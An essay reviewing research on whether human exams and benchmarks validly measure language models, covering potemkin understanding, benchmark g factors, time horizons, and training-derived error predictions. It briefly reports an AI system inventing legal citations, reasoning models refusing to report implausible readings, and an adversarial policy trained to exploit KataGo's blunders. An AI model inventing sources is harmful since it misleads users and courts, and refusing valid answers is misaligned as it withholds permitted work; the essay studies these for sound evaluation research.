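Nobody can answer all the keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept. Suppose people only ever have three ideas of a haiku: a poem with the correct 5-7-5 syllable pattern, a poem with a mistaken 5-8-5 pattern, or any poem with three lines. A teacher could test their understanding with one question, by showing them a 5-8-5 poem and asking whether it is a haiku. Only those with the correct idea would say no.

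Suppose a model accepts 5-7-5 poems unless they mention snow. It will answer the teacher's question correctly but reject a good haiku about snow. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a "potemkin", after the fake villages that supposedly hid the absence of real ones.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that exams designed for people are only valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways. This is slightly too strong. A model could misunderstand a concept in a way no person would and still fail the exam, as it should. The exam would be valid if its questions caught every misunderstanding that models have. Examiners could write such questions if they knew how models go wrong, but knowing how people go wrong isn't enough.

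### How often models failed to use what they could define

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The keystone was a definition of the concept, which the models gave correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The researchers counted failures only on concepts the model had defined correctly.

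| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate, for classification, is on a different scale from the others. A model that guesses will classify half of the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean "no better than guessing". The note with their results mentions this scaling only for classification, but *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three rates. This probably makes the models look better at generating and editing than they were.

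In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote a poem that didn't follow it. When asked, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme. This combination of answers would be strange from a person, but the study didn't measure how often people who can define a concept fail to use it. In the LessWrong post, the author regrets this omission but doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time. People can memorise definitions that they can't apply, which is why good exams ask students both to define concepts and to use them.

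Mancoridis and colleagues considered this problem and simulated longer exams in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. Models that passed these exams did only modestly better on further questions. But the researchers counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered ten more questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would have only about a 35% chance of getting all ten right, if its errors were independent. Some failures might also come from the test situation, such as a misread instruction, rather than from misunderstanding the concept.

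The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was one. On the same doubled scale, disagreement averaged 0.22, which means that models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 0.03. These contradictions complicate the framework, which assumes that a model has one interpretation of each concept. A model that often contradicts itself may not have a fixed interpretation, even a strange one.

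Their second procedure is automatic. A model answers a question from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. If the answer is correct, the model writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers. The researchers also ask it for some slightly wrong answers, in case it marks everything as correct. About 31% of the grades didn't match what the researchers expected, which they doubled to get a failure rate of 0.62.

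Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because a model might also approve its own mistakes, which would then go unnoticed. It is closer to a lower bound on errors of any kind. If a model makes an arithmetic slip and then catches it, the procedure counts a failure, though people also make and catch such slips when they check their work. A model could also have answered the original multiple-choice question correctly by luck.

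Two early reasoning models in the second procedure, o1-mini and o3-mini, both scored 0.66, slightly worse than average. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 0.50. So the extra training for reasoning didn't remove these failures, even in a model that rarely contradicted itself on the simpler test. But all the models date from early 2025 or before, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often current models fail. The argument about exams applies whenever models have misunderstandings that the questions weren't designed to catch, whatever the exact rates.

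### A general factor in machines

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, g, explains this. Psychologists often measure the pattern with a principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

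Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same analysis to language models, using benchmarks as the tests. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variation in these models' scores.

Much of this could simply be because models improved over time. Among children aged five to 15, vocabulary and running speed would be correlated even if they were unrelated among children of the same age. Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose with release date, then analysed how far each model was above or below the trend. The component still accounted for 77% of the variation, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated.

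The "fall" in the paper's title is less certain. The component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies building more specialised models. That is plausible, but seven models is a very small sample, and he describes his results as provisional. A second factor may have appeared after September 2024, but only four models from that period had the scores he needed, which was too few for his statistical test.

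He also removed the general component from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which, for example, models gain knowledge at the expense of programming. But the arithmetic alone could produce these negative correlations. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the component, so removing it forces each model's five remainders to add up to about zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

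Larger studies support this pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac, used 12 tests and 591 models, and according to Krakauer its general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 when the benchmarks belong to different categories. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found separate factors for language modelling and reasoning. The positive correlations seem well established, but the number of factors may depend on which models and tests researchers choose.

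### What the factor implies about intelligence

Psychologists disagree about what g is in people. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic, argued that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because tests share some of them. According to another theory, separate abilities help one another develop, so they become correlated even without a common cause. Krakauer distinguishes between g as a statistical summary, which these critics accept, and g as a cause, which they reject.

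Language models have no childhood and no brain, but their test scores are correlated at least as strongly as people's. This supports the critics on one point, that the correlations alone are poor evidence for any particular biological explanation. The results from models don't show that human g lacks a biological cause, since the same statistical pattern can have different causes in people and machines.

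Scale is an obvious candidate for the cause of the general factor in models. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a separate analysis by Kearns in which the general factor also correlated with the number of parameters. If scale explains the factor, the factor has a real cause, but few people would call a parameter count a mental ability.

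Some researchers validate a new intelligence benchmark by showing that its results agree with older ones, but Sühr and colleagues point out that all of these benchmarks might be measuring how much computation went into training. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that researchers who look for g in machines adopt two disputed assumptions from psychology: that g explains human intelligence, and that the usual tests cover the abilities that matter.

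A general factor also describes differences between models, not the pattern of abilities within any one model. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on algebra but 10, 20 and 30 on counting. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet each model scores much higher on algebra than on counting, which would be very strange in a person. So even a strong general factor wouldn't justify expecting a model that is good at algebra to be good at counting.

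### Problems with the human score

Comparisons with people also need a reliable human score. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like ones, which also resemble people in their errors, uncertainty and disagreements. Many benchmarks presented as tests of human-like thinking have one official answer per question, and some include no human data.

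Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions sampled from nine benchmarks on social reasoning, moral judgement, humour and similar topics. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about supportive language, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. One question asked how supportive it is to say "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art". The official answer was "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 out of 100 on average, where 100 meant definitely supportive.

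A model that always gave the official answer would therefore outscore people on these benchmarks while answering less like a person. Ying and colleagues chose subjective topics on purpose, so the 69.7% doesn't suggest that the answers to mathematics benchmarks are equally doubtful. For questions with no correct answer, they recommend comparing the model's whole distribution of responses with people's. If 60% of people think an action is permissible and 40% don't, a model that always calls it permissible agrees with the majority but doesn't reproduce the disagreement.

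Their results also make the lack of a human comparison in the potemkin study more important. People disagreed with the official answers about 30% of the time, and models in the potemkin study misclassified about 28% of the examples. The questions were different, so these figures don't show that people and models do equally well. But researchers would need to give people the same questions to know whether the models' failure rate is unusual.

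Some human tests are also too narrow for the purpose. Psychologists designed the Sally-Anne test, the question about the moved marble, to find out when children develop a particular ability. Ying and colleagues cite a review that found 220 tasks and measures for understanding other minds, but many AI evaluations use only tests like Sally-Anne. That test is also so well known that a model has probably read its questions and answers during training.

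### What a score can still show

Defenders of human tests can reply that they only want to measure what a system achieves. Ilić and Gignac raise this possibility in their subtitle, where they ask whether their results indicate "artificial general intelligence or achievement", and Krakauer says they favour achievement. Burnell and colleagues' framework at Google DeepMind is also meant to measure what systems accomplish, however they do it. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. This is evidence that the models were better at choosing the correct answers, whether or not they have anything like human emotional intelligence.

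The reply works for questions like those on the test. Mancoridis and colleagues agree that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. But people usually give exams to learn about something beyond the exam questions. A manager can't tell from Schlegel and colleagues' result how well a model would handle an angry customer, although a similar score from a human job applicant might be a useful indication.

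Researchers reported that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, which lawyers in the United States take to qualify. But in 2025 a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. Examiners have little reason to check whether candidates invent cases, because few people who know enough law to pass would do so. The exam can therefore be a fair measure of legal knowledge in both people and machines, but a much worse guide to whether someone can rely on a machine's legal work.

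Test scores are also still useful for ranking similar models. Even Sühr and colleagues, whose paper is titled "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests", agree that benchmarks are valuable for comparing models and tracking progress. When researchers rebuilt the test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. People and models learn from very different data, so a model that beats people on one test may not beat them on a similar one.

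An average score can mislead even when we compare only models. MMLU has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry, so extra training on law can raise a model's average much more than extra training on chemistry. The larger gain wouldn't show that learning law makes a model more generally intelligent than learning chemistry does.

Researchers can also use human tests to study how closely a model's answers resemble those of a suitable sample of people. This is useful for simulating survey respondents, for example, and it doesn't require the model to have the trait that the test measures in people.

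A human test can be a starting point for a machine test if researchers recalibrate it. They would have to check which items vary together across models and whether the scores predict behaviour outside the test. Zhou and colleagues partly do this by judging their ability profiles on how well they predict success on new questions. This standard doesn't require people and models to share a trait.

Sühr and colleagues prefer new tests designed for AI, but they admit that these would also have to be calibrated on a population, and nobody knows which one. One leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, and a calibration could be out of date within months. AI researchers do have a large advantage over psychologists, because they can change a model's training or reorder the options in a question, then rerun the test on a model that doesn't remember the first attempt.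 This lets them test directly whether changing a supposed trait changes the score, which is very hard to do with people.

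## Predicting a model's errors from human experience or from its training

Anyone who uses a language model has to guess what it will get right. Few users have studied its test results, so they ask it some questions and judge from the answers what else to trust it with, much as they would judge a new colleague. In both cases they rely on what they know about which abilities go together in people, and researchers can check how accurate the resulting predictions are. A rival method starts from what developers trained the model to do and works out where that training is likely to cause errors.

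### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, surveyed people online to learn how they generalise from a model's answers. They drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark meant to be difficult for language models. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and revised the estimate.

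For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds at all. The researchers therefore trained a small language model called BERT to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used more of those as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

They then tested how predictable the changes of mind were, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. A predictor that used only the correctness of the earlier answer scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised the score to 0.69. BERT, which had the text of the questions, scored 0.81. It also predicted that people were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (46%) than after a correct one (32%).

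People generalise fairly consistently, but their predictions can be consistently wrong. Meta's Llama-2 70B worked out a figure in an economics problem but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the positions of players on a soccer team in one question but failed on an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

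### How a better model could do worse

Suppose one model can do arithmetic and no other mathematics. A better model can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. The better model would score higher on any fixed test of these subjects. But a user soon learns to give the weaker model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user assumes the better model can handle all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided among them, a third of its answers are wrong.

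To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well their answers matched people's expectations. They used BERT to estimate what a person would believe after seeing one answer. If that belief is a 70% chance of success, the model earns 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. For situations where mistakes are more harmful, they gave wrong answers more weight. The weight depends on how confident a user must be before relying on the model. At the 99% level, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a correct one.

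| Model | Score at the 50% level | Score at the 99% level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% level and worst at the 99% level. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, because a good answer leads people to expect too much.

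The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% level, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. Because of how the researchers normalise the score, at that level it reflects almost only how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong, so getting fewer wrong doesn't improve a model's score. By this estimate, people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, only a point or two more than they would have given Alpaca. A better model could therefore mislead people in this way and still cause them less trouble overall.

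There doesn't seem to be a direct repeat of the survey with newer models. The closest independent work is *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), which showed in laboratory experiments that people expect AI to find the same tasks easy or hard as humans do. People treated a failure on a task they found easy, or a success on one they found hard, as highly informative about a system's overall performance. This can lead them to reject a useful system because of one silly mistake. The same assumption can therefore produce too much trust or too little, depending on which answer a person sees first.

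More experience may not fix this quickly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. However, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites studies in which people could often predict when and how an image classifier would go wrong, although some of its mistakes baffled them.

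### How well human time predicts success

The best evidence for using human experience to predict a model's errors comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person from a second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the rest, then ran AI models on the same tasks. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate.

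For a single model, they fitted this curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. So h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls its time horizon. For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, h was about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. If the factor for o3 was five, the model had an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and, on the same curve, a 20% chance of completing one of about nine hours.

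The relation is strong partly because the tasks vary so widely in length. A task that takes a person a second differs from one that takes a day in almost every way that could affect a machine's performance. Kwa and colleagues say that tasks of the same human length vary widely in difficulty for models, so human time is less helpful for predicting which of two one-hour tasks a model will do better on. Models also did worse than task length predicted on "messier" tasks, such as those where the situation keeps changing.

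It also matters whose time researchers measure. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. That makes sense if a model, like a contractor, has the general skills but doesn't know the project.

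The time a task takes people could predict a model's success even if the model solves problems quite differently, because longer tasks usually have more steps, and each step is a chance to fail. A system with a 99% chance of getting each step right has about a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps. A constant failure rate can't be the whole explanation, though. It would make a model's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and METR found a bigger drop.

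METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has since described the method's measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in a set, researchers can't tell at what task length its success rate would fall to half. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human work, because researchers have to time people on them. METR's 2025 study already used more than 2,500 hours of human work, and people succeeded in only about half their attempts at its longer tasks.

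### Failures on easy tasks

How hard people find a task can predict a model's success well on average, even when the model has a jagged profile, succeeding at some hard tasks and failing at some easy ones. It can still be a poor guide to which easy tasks the model can be trusted with.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. They rated each question by how often they expected an average person to fail it. Models answered fewer questions correctly as the questions got harder for people, but they still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, including low ones. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, though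 it was nearly perfect on easy science questions.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and a badly written question can make a good model look unreliable. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes removing faulty questions from well-known benchmarks. In most of the benchmarks, these questions caused most of the models' apparent errors. Almost every leading model of the time still made mistakes on almost every cleaned set of simple questions.

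*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents operate a computer, classifies tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Time for a person | Share that was hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

Human difficulty works as a predictor here too, but only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. The developers attribute this to the perception and interaction the tasks require. People barely notice the effort of finding a button on a crowded screen, so it adds little to their time. The percentages for the shortest tasks are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that there were few such tasks, so the 11.1% could be quite inaccurate.

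Word puzzles also suggest that some difficulties affect people and models alike, while others are common among models but not people. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people easily found words such as "data" and "papa", but models missed them more than 92% of the time. Models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, although the two comparisons used different units. To predict the difficulties that people don't share, researchers need to know something about the models.

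### Deriving errors from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrow from biology the method of predicting a system's abilities from the problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcracker, a bird, buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later. A biologist who knew only this would expect it to remember places better than a related bird that relies less on stored food, and experiments confirm that it does. McCoy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, which spent most of their training learning to predict the next word of text from the internet.

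They derive three predictions. Models should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. A likely input should also help, though less. These effects should appear even in tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer and the likelihood of the text is irrelevant.

A shift cipher has such a rule. The sender moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The researchers had GPT-4 decode ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They also made unlikely sentences by replacing some of the words and shuffling them, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The shift was the same for both, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the unlikely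 ones.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is how probable a decoded sentence is, given the coded message. The first term on the right is how well the sentence fits the message under the cipher, and the last is how common the sentence is in general. With perfect knowledge of the cipher, every sentence but the correct one would have a fit of zero, so it wouldn't matter how common they were. But suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly and gives the correct sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common, multiplying fit by commonness gives it 2, against 0.9 for the correct sentence, so the wrong one comes out as more probable. The researchers claim only that training pushes models towards behaving as if they did this calculation, not that they carry it out.

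GPT-4's mistakes often look like this. When decoding a message with a shift of 12 that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times as common online because people use it to hide spoilers. A person who could decode one could almost certainly decode the other.

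| Task for GPT-4 | More likely case | Less likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message, by likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words, by likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a message, by likelihood of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, by how common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

The results support all three predictions. McCoy and colleagues claim only that one case is harder for models than another, not that models can't do the harder one. They used simple prompts, and note that asking a model to work step by step can raise accuracy substantially.

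McCoy, Yao and colleagues softened their view of human tests a little between versions of their paper. In the 2023 preprint, they conclude that researchers should not evaluate language models as if they were human. In the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), they describe human-inspired analyses as valuable and their own approach as complementary. The milder position fits the evidence better, because the experiments don't compare forecasts based on a model's training with forecasts based on what people find difficult.

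### Whether reasoning models escape the pattern

Reasoning models are a good test because their developers also train them to solve problems. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments with an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more thinking tokens when the answer was unlikely.

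Task frequency affected o1 less than it had affected earlier models. At first, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of each task, possibly because the tasks were too easy for it. The researchers made two of them harder, and o1 then did better on the common version of both. When every word in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. In the shift cipher task, it was better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the sentences were less likely. For acronyms, its accuracy was almost the same with the first letters of words (100%) as with the second letters (99.9%), but it used far more thinking tokens for the second letters.

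Later cipher studies are consistent with this explanation but don't test it as directly. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1 decoding a message correctly, although its written reasoning repeatedly expressed doubt about the result because it "does not make sense in English". R1 then failed to encode a message with the same shift. In *CipherBank* (2025), mistakes in names made up 38% of one model's errors with a shift of 13. Names are hard to guess from context, but interpreting this figure also requires knowing how much of the text consisted of names. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a way of writing better instructions for models, found larger improvements on the less common shifts.

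The models in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current models can do. A system that can write and run a short program could avoid the problem, because the program would shift every letter correctly whether or not the sentence made sense. Predictions based on training therefore have to account for all of a system's training and tools, and they become less definite as developers add more of both.

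### Superhuman programs that lost to weak play

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, but lost to human amateurs. Nobody expects a person who regularly beats Go professionals to lose almost every game to someone whom amateurs can beat.

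The opponent won by leading KataGo into serious blunders unlike the mistakes people make. KataGo still lost 72% of the games when it examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needed to surpass any person. Human experts learned to beat several superhuman programs in the same way, without a computer's help. Further training against the attack didn't remove KataGo's core weakness.

A person who is very strong at Go has no basic weakness that weaker players can easily exploit. KataGo was also very strong, beating excellent opponents who played normally, but it did have such a weakness. A rating based on those games would predict the results of other normal games well, but would be very bad at predicting games in which the opponent exploited that weakness.

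It is not clear that a forecast based on KataGo's training would have done better. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so one might expect it to be weak in situations that rarely arise in such games. But Wang and colleagues point out that one might also hope self-play would make a program robust, because each side practises punishing the other's mistakes. KataGo's training gave them a reason to look for a weakness, but they couldn't tell from it what they would find. They found the weakness by training an opponent to search for it.

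### A direct contest

The time people take to complete a task is most useful for estimating a model's average success across tasks of very different lengths, in fields where suitable people have been timed. The model's training task is most useful for comparing cases that follow the same rule but differ in how familiar they are. Success at one of these uses doesn't show that either method is better overall.

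Ordinary test questions can't easily settle it, because the two methods often make the same forecast. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a set of Dutch word puzzles, familiar answers were easier for both people and models. A fair contest would need plenty of tasks on which the forecasts differ, as in two of these four groups:

| | Common in training text | Rare in training text |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Name the day after Monday | Decode a short, odd sentence with a shift of 12 |
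| **Hard for people** | Reproduce the proof of a famous theorem | Prove an unfamiliar theorem |

Researchers would time people on every task and ask others to predict a model's success after seeing a few of its answers. They would separately estimate how common each task and answer is in text, ideally using a model whose training data is public. They could also ask the model to predict its own success, although *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could identify only the hardest problems. On the rest, their difficulty ratings were barely related to whether they answered correctly.

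Everyone would submit forecasts before the models took the test, and the models would be new ones that nobody had used to develop a forecasting method. Zhou and colleagues' method should be tested too, since they have already shown that ratings of what a question demands can predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks. If human time and text frequency together gave better forecasts than either one alone, that would support the idea that people and models share some difficulties but not others. If human time didn't improve the forecasts once researchers knew how common a task was, it might have worked in METR's study largely because long tasks tend to be unusual.

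The contest would also need a round in which researchers search for failures, as Wang and colleagues did. A random sample of Go games would almost never include the ones that KataGo lost, so any forecaster who always predicted a KataGo win would have looked very accurate.

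## Whether an unhuman method can be real competence

KataGo's losses to such weak play could mean that it never really knew how to play Go, or that it plays very well by a method with an unhuman weakness. Millière and Rathkopf, whose article on anthropocentric bias appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026, think researchers are too quick to deny machines competence. They call it auxiliary oversight when researchers assume that a failed test always shows a missing ability, even though something irrelevant to the ability could have caused the failure. They call it mechanistic chauvinism when researchers dismiss a successful method because it differs from the human one.

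### Failures with an irrelevant cause

Researchers test whether animals recognise themselves by putting a mark on an animal's body and showing it a mirror. An animal that tries to remove the mark passes. But an animal might recognise itself and still fail because it doesn't care about the mark.

Language models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test, such as having too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. In one test, someone is making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and the model had to fill the gap in "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds of refinement its top choice was "jars", and after more rounds it was "glow sticks", the correct answer.

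That example shows that irrelevant causes exist, but researchers still have to show that one of them explains a particular failure.

### Asking about grammar or measuring it

A language model gives a probability to any sentence, so researchers can study its grammar without asking it a question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared this method with asking the model directly. They used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one test, they checked whether the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. In the other, they put both sentences in a prompt and asked which was more grammatically correct, 1 or 2, then repeated the question with the order swapped. To answer, a model has to interpret the question and match its choice to a number, as well as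 know the grammar.

Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Comparing probabilities generally gave better results than asking the models directly, and two families of models did little better than guessing when asked directly. The gap between the two methods tended to be smaller in larger models. Hu and Frank had predicted this from research on children, who often know something before they can cope with a test of it.

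They found a similar gap between writing the answer to a digit puzzle and choosing it from a list. On trick questions, the gap didn't shrink by a statistically significant amount. In one of these questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The correct price for the coat is $1.50, but larger models strongly preferred intuitive wrong answers such as $3.

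Probability isn't the same as grammaticality. People sometimes write the ungrammatical "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", but hardly anyone writes "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which is grammatical. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that a sentence's probability depends on both its message and its grammar. When two sentences have almost the same message, as the two about Rachelle do, the difference in their probabilities mainly reflects grammar.

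Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical may not test the same knowledge as measuring the probabilities it assigns. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no sign that models' judgments of sentences draw on their own probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests that models may instead use a separate store of facts about language, comparable to knowing a bread recipe, although it notes that the 2025 conclusion depends on null results. If that suggestion is right, a model's answers about grammar, whether good or bad, are poor evidence about the grammar it uses when it writes.

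### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the subject and verb "man" and "holds" sit between "keys" and its verb, "are". Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested whether four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Without a phrase like "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds". With such a phrase, they did worse than chance on it in one condition, where the first and third nouns were plural. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", they would usually give "hold" a higher probability than "holds".

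People also find the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance in an earlier experiment in Italian, which several of the same researchers report in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020).

Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, he put a few examples in the prompt to make the conditions more equal, and language models then did as well as people or better. They even succeeded on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiment. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that people may also need some practice to do well on the hardest cases.

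The models' examples and the people's training could each have taught a skill that was missing before, so this possibility is no reason to credit only people with the ability. It is also hard to see how a model could learn to handle nested grammar from a few sentences if it had no relevant ability already.

More recent models can still go wrong when a sentence describes something unlikely. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 9,720 questions about 360 nested sentences, some plausible and some not. Reasoning models were more accurate than others, but their written reasoning suggests that they sometimes chose the plausible reading over the one the grammar requires, or refused to report an implausible one. This is a better reason to doubt their grasp of nesting than the GPT-2 results, because the models failed where the grammatical reading was implausible.

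### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy puzzle. In one, [a b c d] becomes [a b c e], and the solver must change [i j k l] in the same way. Most people answer [i j k m]. A model might have learned to do this from similar puzzles in its training text, so in *Response* (2023) Damian Hodel and Jevin West scrambled the alphabet. The new order includes the run k w b f z t and, later, q a h v g m.

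If [q a h v] becomes [q a h m], what does [k w b f] become? The first three letters stay the same. In this puzzle's reordered alphabet, v is followed by g and then m, so the last letter moves forward two places. The letter two places after f is t, which gives [k w b t]. Someone who mistakenly used the usual alphabet would answer [k w b h].

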